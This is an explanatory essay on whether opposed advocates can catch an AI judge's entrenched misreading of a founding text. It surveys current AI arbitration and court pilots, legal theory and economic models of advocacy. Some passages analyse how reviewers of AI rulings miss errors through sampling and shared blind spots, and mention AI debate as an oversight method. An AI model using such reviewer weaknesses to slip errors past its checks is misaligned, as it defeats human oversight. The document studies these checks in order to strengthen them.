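# Adversarial advocacy as a check on AI judges

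## AI judges, founding texts and the problem of an unnoticed misreading

In adversarial advocacy, opposing parties argue a dispute, usually through lawyers, before a judge who decides between them. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries rely on it to expose errors before a ruling becomes final. AI systems have begun to take part in judging, and adversarial advocacy is one possible check on them. The most concerning errors are misreadings of the governing text, because a single misreading can decide many cases.

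The problem is clearest for an AI interpreter, an AI system that decides what a founding text requires in particular cases. A founding text is a constitution, charter or similar document that the interpreter must apply and may not amend. The interpreter is also an AI judge when it hears a dispute between parties. To decide a case, it must settle on a reading, which is a proposed meaning of a passage that is specific enough to decide the case. For example, "Everyone has the right to a fair hearing" is too general to settle most disputes, but one possible reading of it is that a fair hearing includes the chance to question witnesses.

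### Where practice stands in late 2026

Most systems in use don't go this far, because a human still signs the decision. How much the human does before signing varies widely.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a private body that administers arbitrations, in which a private decision-maker rather than a court decides a dispute. On 3 November 2025, it opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (AAA, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first tool that a major arbitral institution had deployed to generate awards, and reported that the AAA had trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. The service has since expanded to commercial disputes, but it still handles only two-party, documents-only cases, and both parties must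 opt in, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page. The AAA's *Release Notes* add that the claim must be for money and that binding arbitration is not available in California.

The parties first file position statements with their evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises these, and the parties correct the summaries. It then produces an overview of the case, with the key issues and a timeline, on which the parties may comment. After that, the parties take no further part. The system analyses the key issues and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the work, revises it where needed and issues the result. Because the parties never see the analysis or the draft, each side can argue for its own reading of the contract at the start but cannot respond to the reading the system adopts.

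In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* called the human role central. The legal scholar Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, considers it secondary and quotes the AAA's chief technology officer, who described the concept as "to let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates the output. An arbitrator who mainly validates a finished draft is acting as a checker, even if the arbitrator has both sides' papers. There may have been little to check so far. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it.

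Judges in public courts use language models (AI systems that generate text) mostly for research. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues wrote to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%. Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and the same number selected "make decisions". These figures are uncertain because fewer than a quarter of the judges replied, some may not want to admit using AI, and several did not know what their own clerks were doing.

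Court pilots are moving towards using AI to draft rulings. Since February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court has been testing an "AI clerk" from the company Learned Hand. Six judges and their research attorneys use it to research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. The court says that it tests the tool on motions it has already decided and that deployment is months or years off, though its contract permits testing on live cases. Riverside County is testing the same product, mainly for research memos, and does not use it to draft tentative rulings. India's government is piloting a research assistant for judges, according to *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). Chinese courts have gone further. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes software there that finds similar cases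 and drafts judgments. *AI-Judicial Simulation*, by Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, uses the term "simulated judgments" for the general pattern, in which a language model helps to write the opinion while the human judge keeps final control and responsibility.

In England and Wales, current policy gives AI a much smaller role in judging than it is expected to have. The courts service, HMCTS (2026), lists transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation as the uses it is exploring. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, committed judges to AI that supports their decisions and does not replace them. Yet Vos (2026), the head of civil justice, considers it inevitable in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* that routine decisions will be "informed or directed by machines", at first only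 where the parties agree. Vos expects that agreement to become automatic once litigants see how much faster and cheaper the machine is. Sinha (2026), in *UK judge says AI will decide cases*, reports that by August Vos was urging Australian lawyers to resist autonomous machine decisions made without the parties' fully informed consent.

Vos would keep human judges for final appeals about a person's basic rights, where founding texts matter most. European law may require something similar. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in the justice system, and Vos doubts whether a machine could ever be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. But constitutional questions also come up well before a final appeal. The Los Angeles contract would allow the AI clerk to assist with motions to suppress evidence, which often turn on whether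 a police search was constitutional. An AI system that drafts thousands of such rulings does much of the work of interpreting the constitution, even if a human judge signs each one.

### One bad ruling, or the same bad reading every time

Some of an AI judge's errors are plain mistakes, such as citing a case that does not exist or overlooking a date in the file. Anyone who checks the ruling against its sources can find these mistakes, and the next ruling may well be free of them. Suttle mentions a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same models, given the same facts and law, often reached different conclusions. This inconsistency can hurt litigants, but people can detect it by comparing the rulings.

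A departure leaves no such trace. It is a reading that the interpreter applies but that the text does not support under the accepted methods of interpretation, which draw on the ordinary sense of the words, their place in the document, the purpose of the provision and earlier decisions. Once a departure has entered a line of rulings, it recurs, and the rulings agree with one another. Suttle also cites Posner and Saran, who found that GPT-4o, by now an old OpenAI model, applied precedent correctly and was swayed less by sympathy for the defendant than human judges are. Those are good qualities in a judge, but they also mean that such a system would follow a mistaken precedent as faithfully as a sound one.

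Suppose a charter provides that "no one may be removed from their home without a fair hearing", and an AI interpreter has decided cases under this clause for years. The first few hundred cases concern houses and flats, and in each the interpreter checks the public register of addresses to confirm that the person lived there, which is a sensible way to prove it. Over time, the interpreter adopts the standard phrase "the applicant's home, as registered". In later rulings that build on these, it writes "home, meaning the registered address". Every outcome so far is correct, because each applicant's home is also their registered address. Then a harbour authority tows away a houseboat on which a family has lived for nine years. The register does not cover moorings, so the interpreter finds that the family had no registered address there, therefore no home there, and therefore no right to a hearing.

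Registration began as evidence that a place was somebody's home and became the test of whether it was. In ordinary speech a home is where a person lives, and the clause is plainly there to stop people from losing that place without a hearing. The register gives a clear rule that lets officials tell in advance whom they owe a hearing. That is a reason to amend the charter, which the interpreter has no power to do. The houseboat is a deliberately easy case. Careful readers could disagree about a tent, or a hotel room rented by the month, and then it would be unclear whether there was a departure from the charter at all.

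### Why a reviewer may pass it

From here on, "reviewer" means a person, panel or AI system that checks the interpreter's rulings without hearing opposed advocates. Suppose a competent reviewer receives the houseboat ruling. The question in the ruling is whether the authority removed the family from a registered address. The reviewer checks the register and finds no entry. The reviewer also confirms that the charter is quoted accurately, the precedents exist and the conclusion follows from them, and so approves the ruling. The error is in the question, which the interpreter had already set. A Los Angeles judge has the same worry about the AI clerk, and told reporters that courts would take its draft as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". This is only one judge's fear, but it is easy to see how it could happen.

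Sampling makes the misreading even harder to notice. If one removal in 500 involves a boat and the reviewer reads 100 rulings drawn at random, the chance that the sample contains no boat is 0.998^100, or about 82%. In that case, the reviewer will find 100 correct outcomes and report, truthfully, that the interpreter is doing well.

Reviewers may also read texts the way the interpreter does. An AI reviewer built on a similar model, with much the same training text, may find "registered address" as natural a reading of "home" as the interpreter did. A human official who has spent years reading the interpreter's rulings may too. Suppose that each of three reviewers has an even chance of noticing the departure. If they miss things independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they share a single blind spot, all three will miss it half the time, and the two extra reviewers add nothing.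 Real panels presumably fall somewhere between, and experiments would be needed to find out where.

A departure also does not look like the errors people have learned to watch for in AI output. Suttle reports that courts in Quebec have annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be substantially AI-drafted. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, which discusses a Canadian decision of this kind, asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI when there are no glaring faults such as hallucinations. In legal work, hallucinations are typically citations of cases that do not exist, and the houseboat ruling has no glaring fault of this kind.

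### Procedure, fact and meaning

Nobody in the reviewer's office has a reason to insist that a boat can be a home. A hearing can include someone who does, and legal systems organise hearings in two main ways. In adversarial procedure, opposed parties choose the issues and present evidence and arguments to a largely passive judge. In inquisitorial procedure, the judge or another neutral official leads the inquiry, including deciding what to investigate and which witnesses to question. English and American civil courts are closer to the adversarial model, and French and German courts to the inquisitorial one, though every real system is a mixture. Both kinds are supposed to follow the maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". Suttle adds that the judge must also be open to persuasion by what both sides say.

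The advocates need not be human. In 2025 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, the briefs from a case he had argued before the US Supreme Court, and had it answer the justices' actual questions. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) recounts the experiment. Unikowsky concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate at the Court, although the model sometimes missed the point of a question. Much stronger models have appeared since.

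What advocates can add depends on whether the court is deciding a fact, such as whether the family lived on the boat, or the meaning of a text, such as whether a boat on which a family lives is a "home". The parties hold most of the evidence about the facts (mooring receipts, photographs, the neighbours' testimony), and a judge who did not hear from them might never learn of it. A judge can consult the charter, its drafting history, dictionaries and earlier rulings without help, which is a reason to think that advocates matter less when the dispute is about meaning. But they may matter more, because a wrong finding of fact harms one family, while a wrong reading affects everyone who lives on a boat, most of whom took no part in the case. New evidence can also show an outsider that a finding of fact was false, but there is no agreed answer against which to check a disputed reading.

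### Who should test the reading

There are four main answers. The traditional common-law answer is to leave the matter to the opposing parties, since the family's advocate has every motive to argue that a boat is a home, and the harbour authority's to reply. The second is to require the court itself to find the right reading, even if nobody in the case has proposed it. The third is to have a neutral advocate advise the court before it rules, as the Advocates General do at the Court of Justice of the European Union. The newest, called debate, comes from AI safety research. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one.

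People who hold these views disagree on five points. The first is whether opposition corrects a judge at all, since an interpreter that has already made several hundred rulings might hear the family's advocate and still rule as before. The second is whether anyone would argue the missing reading, because the family might prefer to take a new mooring and drop the case. Advocates are also unequal, and if the harbour authority has the better one, the interpreter may be swayed by the advocate's skill rather than the merits of the case. Fourth, someone has to bring the challenge and pay for it, which is hard for a family that has just lost its boat. The last point, which applies only to debate, is whether results from experiments with AI debaters carry over to a dispute about the word "home".

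## The case for opposed advocates

The best-known argument for leaving the test to the opposing parties comes from a 1958 report by Lon Fuller and John Randall in the *American Bar Association Journal*. Fuller taught legal philosophy at Harvard and arbitrated labour disputes, and Randall was a practising lawyer. They wrote the report for a joint conference of the bar association and the Association of American Law Schools on what lawyers owe to their clients and the public. As part of their answer, they explained why a judge needs lawyers.

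### How a working guess becomes a ruling

Fuller and Randall began with a judge who has to decide a dispute without advocates, and so must also build the best case for each side. In the houseboat dispute, the judge would have to sympathise with the family enough to think of everything that helps it, and then do the same for the harbour authority. After that the judge would have to step back and distrust both cases, even the cleverest arguments the judge had come up with. Fuller and Randall doubted that one person could play all these roles, and a judge who tries will probably hold something back in each.

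The judge also needs some idea of what the case is about before the evidence means anything. Mooring receipts, for example, may matter only under one theory of the case. So the judge adopts a provisional theory early on, usually a familiar one, because past cases supply a label that seems to fit. Fuller and Randall attributed this to the need to give the hearing some order, not to laziness or prejudice. But the judge then remembers the evidence that supports the theory and gives only partial attention to the evidence against it, so the theory becomes a conclusion without the judge ever having decided that it was right.

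This is premature closure, which means settling on a familiar pattern or meaning before examining the alternatives. Fuller and Randall wrote that adversarial presentation "seems the only effective means" of combatting the "natural human tendency to judge too swiftly" (quoted in Flynn, 1976, *Professional Ethics and the Lawyer's Duty to Self*).

On this account, opposed advocates help because each offers a complete theory of the case, and the judge cannot comfortably settle on one while someone competent is still arguing for the other. This gives the judge time to examine the case's unusual features, even if neither advocate is fair or right.

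Fuller and Randall also pointed out that someone has to choose the questions before a hearing starts. If the judge chooses them and the evidence then shows they were the wrong ones, the judge has to admit a mistake in public, and will be tempted to keep the hearing within its original limits. An advocate who chose a bad question loses only a point in the argument.

In the houseboat case, an interpreter without advocates takes the label "removal from a registered address" from its earlier rulings and checks only the register. It never considers the nine years on board, the children's school records or the lack of any other dwelling, because none of them bears on whether the register has an entry.

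With advocates, the family's side opens by arguing that a home is where people live, which makes all of that evidence relevant. The authority's advocate replies that officials can check a register but not how people live, that hundreds of rulings have used the test, and that if a boat counts then so may a tent. The interpreter now has to decide whether registration is what "home" means or only a way of proving it. It may still rule for the authority, but to do so it has to reject the family's reading, which it had not considered before.

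Fuller and Randall described a judge who settles on a view during a single hearing, but in this example the interpreter's label was fixed long before the family arrived. Advocates in the earlier cases would probably not have prevented this, because every applicant then had a registered address and nobody stood to gain by objecting to the phrase. The family's advocate therefore has to change an established reading, which is presumably harder than keeping a question open.

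An AI system also differs from the solitary judge in a way that weakens the first step of the argument. An operator can run the same model twice from a fresh start, once to build the family's case and once to build the authority's, so arguing fully for one side doesn't interfere with arguing fully for the other. But an operator who does this has in effect appointed two advocates, and so has accepted Fuller and Randall's main point. The only remaining question is who the advocates should be.

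Fuller and Randall based their argument on experience and offered no data. They were also lawyers telling other lawyers that their profession is indispensable, which is a reason for some caution. Psychologists have since tested the claim in the laboratory.

### Two unfair arguments

Opposed advocates may help a judge reach an accurate reading even though each is trying to win. *The Adversary System and the Ethics of Advocacy* (Barrett, 1962) quotes the historian Macaulay's argument that the fairest decision comes when two men argue "as unfairly as possible" on opposite sides, because then no important consideration will escape notice altogether. Macaulay called this certain, which is too strong, since both advocates can miss the same thing. Barrett claims only that the truth has a reasonably better chance of coming out if each side fights to put before the court all its favourable evidence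 and "every rule of law supporting its theory of the case".

Barrett expected advocates to search the law as well as the facts, and to look for weaknesses in the other side's points of law. On that view, the authority's advocate has a duty to find the best argument for the registered-address test, and the family's advocate to find what is wrong with it.

Flynn was less comfortable with the theory. If the contest determines the truth, then the losing lawyer has been arguing for untruths, and many lawyers are liars. Flynn responded with a passage by the legal philosopher Felix Cohen, who compared lawyers to map-makers. A map-maker shows only some aspect of a landscape, and is deceitful only if he pretends the map is complete. A judge with two partial maps drawn for opposite purposes can at least see where they disagree. The comparison works less well if lawyers can invent facts, so the economic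 models below assume they cannot.

### A ruling that has to answer the arguments

*The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978) defines adjudication by how the affected person takes part. A voter takes part by voting, a trader by agreeing to a deal, and a litigant by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who must consider them. The judge at a livestock fair is impartial but may award the prize without listening to any farmer, and so does not adjudicate in Fuller's sense.

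If people can take part in a proceeding only by giving reasons, the proceeding becomes a farce when the decision makes no attempt to be reasonable. A farmer with too many potatoes can trade them for onions without justifying the trade on general grounds, but a judge has to justify a ruling that way, because a litigant who says "I have a right to it" is appealing to a principle that the judge must address.

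An AI interpreter that reads a file and issues a ruling is closer to the livestock judge than to Fuller's court, however accurate it is. Adding advocates also gives reviewers something to check the ruling against. The reviewer in the houseboat case approved a ruling whose steps were all sound. If the record had contained the family's argument that a home is where people live, a reviewer with no special knowledge of boats could have compared the ruling with that argument and noticed any failure to mention where the family lived. Reviewers get this benefit even if the argument doesn't change the interpreter's ruling.

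Some lawyers value the hearing for its own sake. Freedman's *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998) quotes Geoffrey Hazard, a scholar of legal ethics, who ranked the adversary system with free speech as "a pillar of our constitutional system". That may be right, but a right to be heard would still hold even if advocates never changed a ruling, so the right is not evidence that advocates catch departures.

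Fuller also thought that some problems were unsuitable for this treatment. He called them "polycentric", or many-centred, because each part of the answer changes what the other parts should be. He compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand shifts the tension everywhere. One example was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. Whichever museum gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and another picture more, so there is no single issue for the two sides to argue.

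Most cases have some effects that neither side has much reason to raise. Fuller imagined a court that finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. The line's other crossings may be no different, and building underpasses at all of them might kill more people in construction accidents than it saved, but nobody in the case represents the construction workers. Similarly, a ruling that a houseboat is a home could affect mooring fees, marina owners and any other clause of the charter that uses the word "home", and neither the family nor the harbour authority has much reason to mention these effects.

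In Fuller's view, how serious this is depends on how courts treat their earlier rulings. If later judges may restate a precedent when an unforeseen problem arises, courts can deal with complications one case at a time. If judges apply the precedent's words literally, courts can safely handle much less. An AI interpreter that copies "home, meaning the registered address" from one ruling to the next is applying precedent literally. Advocacy is most likely to work on an interpreter that is open to revising its earlier wording.

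### When each side holds some of the evidence

Economists have asked when a decision-maker can rely on information from people who want to win. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) considered parties who can withhold facts but cannot forge them. A sophisticated judge, who knows what a party wants and what it is likely to know, may need to hear from only one such party. The judge treats silence as a sign that the withheld fact hurts the party's case, so the party does better to disclose any fact less damaging than what the judge would otherwise assume.

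An unsophisticated judge believes what the parties prove and draws no conclusion from what is missing. One party can easily mislead such a judge by leaving things out. Adding an opposed party prevents this under the right conditions, because whoever would lose from a wrong decision has both the motive and the means to correct it. Suppose the full facts favour the family, but the judge is about to rule for the authority because nobody has shown that anyone lived on the boat. The family wants a different result and has the receipts, so it produces them. If the full facts favour the authority, the authority has the same reason to speak up.

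The conditions are demanding:

- The parties between them know the relevant facts, and each knows the facts that would help it.
- They can prove those facts cheaply, and they cannot fabricate evidence.
- Their interests are opposed, so that one of them prefers the correct decision to any mistake the judge might make.
- The judge understands the evidence on seeing it and decides accordingly.

Opposition alone is not enough, because the result no longer holds if the family has lost its receipts or if both sides would rather withhold some fact.

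*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1996; journal version 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who relies on the two opposing parties. It finds the adversarial procedure strictly better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, because improvements in a party's information bring increasing returns, while improvements in the arbitrator's own information do not.

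A simplified example shows where increasing returns can come from. Suppose the family and the authority are equally likely to be in the right. An arbitrator working alone finds proof of the truth 70% of the time and otherwise guesses, and so is wrong in 15% of cases. Suppose instead that the family has proof 90% of the time when it is in the right, and the authority 50% of the time when it is in the right. The average is still 70%. If neither side produces proof, the arbitrator should rule against the family, because a family in the right would nearly always have had proof. The arbitrator is then wrong only when the family is in the right but has no proof, which happens in 5% of cases.

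The advantage comes from what the arbitrator can infer from a party's silence. Arbitrators who search alone and find nothing learn nothing about who is right, but when a well-informed party has nothing to show, that counts against it, and more so the better informed it is. In this small example, the advantage disappears if the two parties are equally well informed at 70%, and it grows as one becomes better informed than the other. The arbitrator must also be able to interpret silence, which Milgrom and Roberts's unsophisticated judge cannot do.

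These results depend on the details of the procedure. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) builds on Shin's set-up but makes the parties pay for their evidence. A party may find one piece of evidence or two, and the second, if it exists, settles the matter. When the party reports only one, the court can't tell whether it is hiding another. The opponent may then cross-examine the witness with questions designed to make them look evasive, and some honest witnesses fail this test.

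Fluet and Lanzi find that, for a given body of evidence, cross-examination alone shifts some errors from one party to the other without reducing them overall. Both parties then expect to gain less from gathering evidence, so they gather less, and the court makes more mistakes than it would without cross-examination. Letting a witness's own lawyer ask further questions afterwards reduces errors for a given body of evidence, but the parties still have less reason to gather it. For the houseboat hearing, this suggests that letting the authority attack the family's account is of little use unless the family can reply.

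Not all the models favour the parties. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither regime is better in general. In their comparison, the parties have better information, but the ideal official investigator is neutral. The court in the adversarial regime works from the most favourable piece of evidence that each side produces, while the investigator averages everything found.

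### What it costs to make someone look

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties already have the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, assume that nobody has gathered the facts yet, and ask how to get someone to investigate both sides of a question. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate this model in *Sequential Advocacy* before extending it. The model fits a dispute about a charter quite well.

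Suppose the interpreter has always read "fair hearing" as requiring fourteen days' notice. There may be a good argument for a longer period and, independently, a good argument for a shorter one. If only one turns up, the period should change in the direction it supports. If neither turns up, or both do and cancel out, the period should stay at fourteen days. Looking into one side takes K in effort and succeeds with probability x, which is the chance that a good argument exists multiplied by the chance that a search would find it. The employer cannot verify effort or write a contract around the arguments found, so pay can depend only on the decision. Pay also cannot be negative.

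Start with one investigator, who earns a reward w if the notice period changes in either direction and nothing if it stays at fourteen days. Looking into one side gives an expected gain of xw − K. Looking into both costs 2K and earns the reward only if exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2x(1−x). For the investigator to prefer looking into both sides,

2x(1−x)w − 2K ≥ xw − K, which gives w ≥ K/[x(1−2x)].

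The term 1−2x comes from the effect of a second search on the investigator's chance of a reward. The search helps if it succeeds where the first failed, which happens with probability x(1−x). It hurts if both succeed, which happens with probability x², because the two arguments then cancel and the investigator loses the reward. The net gain in that chance is x(1−2x), which falls to zero when x reaches 1/2. If x is 1/2 or more, no reward will make the investigator look into both sides. Rewarding the investigator for leaving the notice period alone doesn't help, because the investigator can get that result by doing no work.

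With two advocates, one earns w only if the period lengthens, and the other only if it shortens. Each wins when their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which has probability x(1−x), so a reward of K/[x(1−x)] is enough to make each of them search. Opposing arguments can still cancel out, but this no longer stops anyone from searching, because each advocate looks only for arguments on their own side.

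At x = 0.3, the single investigator needs a reward of K/(0.3 × 0.4), or about 8.3K, and earns it 42% of the time, so the expected pay is 3.5K. Each advocate needs K/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.8K, and earns it 21% of the time, for an expected K. The pair therefore cost 2K, exactly the cost of the work. The gap widens as searching becomes more productive:

| Chance that one search succeeds (x) | Expected pay, one investigator | Expected pay, two advocates |
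|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25K | 2K |
| 0.3 | 3.5K | 2K |
| 0.4 | 6K | 2K |
| 0.45 | 11K | 2K |
| 0.5 or more (below 1) | no reward works | 2K |

So a single investigator is hardest to motivate when there is the most to find. But this result depends on tying pay to decisions. If a superior can recognise a thorough file and reward it directly, one conscientious official may do as well as two advocates. AI advocates are not paid, but developers who train a model by rewarding the decisions it obtains would face much the same problem, unless they could score the quality of its search.

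Beniers and colleagues found a complication when the searches take time. If the advocate for longer notice succeeds early, the opponent can no longer win seven days and can at best restore fourteen, so an opponent who is paid only for an outright win will stop looking. The employer can fix this by rewarding both advocates when the period stays the same, but must then pay them more than their work costs.

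Having the advocates take turns is cheaper, as in an ordinary exchange of written briefs, where one side files and the other answers. If the first has found a good argument, the second earns K/x for getting the period back to fourteen days. If the first has found nothing, the second earns K/x for an outright win. Taking turns makes the decision slower or, if time is short, the search less complete.

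Dewatripont and Tirole's second argument for advocates is that they have a strong reason to appeal bad decisions. An advocate whose side should have won has lost money, whereas an investigator who earns the same reward for a change in either direction has no reason to object when the judge chooses the wrong one. The houseboat family's advocate will complain about the registered-address ruling, but a salaried reviewer who has already approved it will not. This helps only if the appeal goes to someone who does not already share the interpreter's reading.

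### Nobody can hide a charter

Milgrom and Roberts's result and Shin's are mainly about hidden facts. They apply well to the question of whether the family lived on the boat, but less well to the meaning of "home", because neither side can hide a clause of the charter.

An advocate can still point to details in the text that the interpreter has overlooked. Suppose the charter's voting clause refers to a citizen's "registered address". The drafters evidently had that phrase available but wrote "home" in the removal clause. The interpreter has had both clauses from the start but no reason to compare them. Once the family's advocate compares them, anyone can check the wording, and the effect is much like disclosing a document. Milgrom and Roberts's reasoning applies fairly well to this kind of argument.

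It carries over less well if the authority's advocate replies that the drafters used two phrases for the same thing, as drafters often do. No receipt will settle whether they did so here. The requirement that parties can prove what they assert is then not met, and an unsophisticated judge may follow whichever advocate sounded more convincing. None of these models covers a contest between two interpretations of the same agreed material, which economists have modelled separately.

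A weaker form of Shin's inference from silence still holds. If a capable advocate for the authority has searched the drafting history and cites nothing from it, the history probably contains little that helps the authority. But the interpreter could search the history itself, and would then not need to infer anything from the advocate's silence.

Dewatripont and Tirole's model applies most widely to questions of meaning, because the ignorance in it comes from not having looked. A drafting history may be public but run to ten thousand pages that nobody has read with houseboats in mind. K is then the effort of reading them, which is small for a modern AI system. But the fact that reading takes little effort does not by itself give anyone a reason to look for an argument that would undo their own first finding. Assigning the opposing sides to separate advocates gives someone that reason.

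All three models, however, assume that judges take in the arguments and evidence put before them and give them proper weight. Fuller and Randall thought judges lacked this virtue. Their judge may be shown everything and still not take it in, having already used a familiar label to decide what is relevant. An interpreter with that fault could accept that the point about the voting clause is accurate and still set it aside because it does not bear on whether the boat was registered.

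## The case against leaving the search to the parties

Critics of adversarial procedure mostly accept that an advocate will search hard for whatever helps the client, but they object that other evidence the advocate finds may never reach the judge. If the harbour authority's lawyer finds photographs of the family's nine years on board, the lawyer has no reason to mention them. If the family has lost its own copies, the judge will never learn that the photographs exist.

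### The fight and the truth

Jerome Frank, a US appeals judge, criticized the adversarial system in *Courts on Trial* (1949). He contrasted two theories of trials. Under the "fight" theory, a court gets at the truth by letting each side battle as hard as it can. Under the "truth" theory, a court should use whatever method is best for finding out what happened. Frank argued that the two often conflict, although lawyers like to think they coincide. He thought a lawyer who wants to win will hold back damaging evidence, coach friendly witnesses and make an honest but nervous witness look like a liar. He likened this to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation.

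Frank's criticism was narrower than his rhetoric suggests. Bankowski (1981) explains in *The value of truth* that Frank was worried about how trial courts gather facts, and wanted law students to study those courts instead of the appeal courts. Frank also conceded that partisan lawyers sometimes find evidence that a dispassionate inquiry would overlook, and that they help the judge see fine points in the legal rules that the judge might otherwise miss. The second concession matters more for an AI interpreter, because a departure is an error about a rule.

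### Advocates are paid to win

After nine years as a federal trial judge in New York, Frankel (1975) took up Frank's argument in *The Search for Truth*. When two sides disagree about whether a driver passed a red light, one of them is wrong, but both have lawyers. So a good share of the lawyers in court would lose if the whole truth came out. Frankel estimated that a trial advocate is searching for the truth not much more than half the time, "and then only coincidentally".

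Most of the tactics Frankel disliked are legal. A lawyer must not knowingly use false testimony, but can avoid learning that it is false, for instance by declining to listen to a client's tape recordings. A lawyer can also shop around for an agreeable expert, or stop questioning a witness just before the awkward answer. Frankel granted that hard questioning exposes liars, but it can discredit honest witnesses too. He also noted that people who look for facts in history, geography or medicine do not use the courts' methods. That comparison is a little unfair, since historians do argue with rivals in print, though they are not assigned a side.

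Frankel had tried to be a more active judge, which might seem the obvious remedy, but he intervened less as the years went by. An American trial judge starts without having studied a file and sees the case "from a peak of Olympian ignorance". A judge who interrupts with questions may expose one side's secret without ever suspecting the other's, or pursue a line that better-informed lawyers have already explored and dropped. Frankel admitted, however, that Charles Wyzanski, a trial judge he greatly admired, had come to intervene more.

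Frankel therefore proposed to change the duties of lawyers. Under the draft rule, unless a legal privilege applied, a lawyer would have to:

- tell the court and the other side about relevant evidence and witnesses that the lawyer does not plan to use;
- prevent, or failing that report, any untrue statement by the client or a witness, and any omission that makes a statement misleading;
- question witnesses so as to bring out the whole truth, including qualifications that hurt the client.

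Under Frankel's proposal, lawyers would be responsible for what they knew and for what they would have learned through reasonable diligence, so staying ignorant on purpose would no longer protect them. He borrowed some of the wording from a US securities rule, reasoning that lawyers could hardly call a standard impossible when their business clients already had to meet it.

Frankel conceded that the disclosure duty might be "visionary or outrageous, or both", and asked why a client should pay for a lawyer with divided loyalties. Nevertheless, *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* reports that by 1980 Frankel was also proposing significant limits on client confidentiality, and called these proposals "radical".

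Fluet and Lanzi point out that a duty to disclose can also reduce how much evidence the parties find, because a party that must hand over whatever it finds has less reason to look. The family's lawyer might not interview the neighbours if some of them would say that the boat stood empty every winter. Frankel's diligence standard only partly answers this objection, since a court would have to decide how much looking was reasonable.

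Disclosure might be easier to enforce with AI advocates. An operator can log every document an AI advocate opens and compare the log with what the advocate disclosed, whereas there is no complete record of what a human lawyer has read. The incentive problem would remain if developers trained the advocate purely to win.

### Judges who gather the facts

In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), John Langbein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that German courts do better than American ones because judges, not lawyers, lead the search for facts. Bohlander's *The German Advantage Revisited* sets out Langbein's argument and the reply to it, and assesses both from the position of a German judge.

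A German civil case starts with written pleadings. The plaintiff states a claim, the defendant replies with a version of events and names the supporting evidence, and the plaintiff usually answers. The court then decides which witnesses and experts it needs. The judge questions each witness first, often leaving the lawyers little to ask. The court appoints the expert, who works for the judge and not for a party. In Langbein's account, the court holds as many hearings as it needs, so a litigant surprised at one hearing can prepare a response for the next.

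The lawyers remain partisan. They suggest legal theories and lines of inquiry, nominate witnesses, distinguish earlier decisions and interpret statutes in their clients' favour. So Langbein would take most of the fact-gathering away from the parties and leave them to argue the law.

Ronald Allen and three co-authors replied in 1988 that Langbein had too little data for such a conclusion. They also thought an active judge would prejudge the case, and asked how a court could know at the outset where the "jugular" of a dispute, its decisive point, lay. German judges usually dictate a summary of what a witness says. Allen and colleagues cited a study by Caesar-Wolf to show that a judge can distort the testimony this way, or steer the witness towards the judge's own view. The judge's control of the record thus worsens the premature closure that Fuller and Randall described. Allen and colleagues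 also disputed that German judges really search for facts, since they are allowed to use only what the parties put forward.

Bohlander's description answers some of this. The court picks its witnesses after the exchange of pleadings, so it does not have to guess at the start which issue will decide the case. Judges do polish witnesses' wording, often to spare them embarrassment, and Bohlander considers this questionable but harmless so long as the meaning stays the same. The law lets witnesses and parties hear the statement back and ask for changes, but they usually waive that right when the judge has dictated the statement in front of them, so it can't be much of a safeguard.

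Bohlander found that German practice had moved towards Langbein's picture of who runs the case. German judges have a statutory duty to warn a party whose case is defective on a crucial point. In 1993 the country's highest civil court held that this duty extends in principle to parties with lawyers, and appeal courts had become quick to send cases back when a judge failed to give the warning. Bohlander wrote that by the late 1990s the lawyers' role was mostly to keep a check on the court.

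There is little direct evidence on which system finds facts more accurately. In *A Comparative Law Experiment*, Murray describes how Harvard law students in 1997 tried the same simulated car-accident case under American and then German procedure, with the same witnesses and fact-finders but different lawyers. Murray warned that one simple case could not show that either system had an advantage.

Spamann, in *Legal Origin, Civil Procedure, and the Quality of Contract Enforcement*, found no systematic difference between common-law and civil-law countries in the cost, length or complexity of first-instance cases. On a subjective rating of contract enforceability, common-law countries ranked below German and Scandinavian systems but above French ones. This mildly supports Langbein, but French judges also lead the inquiry, so judicial fact-finding alone can't explain the ranking. The rating also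 doesn't measure how accurate courts' findings are. Cavallini and Cirillo (2024) argue that neither system is superior and that the two are not mutually exclusive. They attribute the differences to history, institutions and the structure of each country's law.

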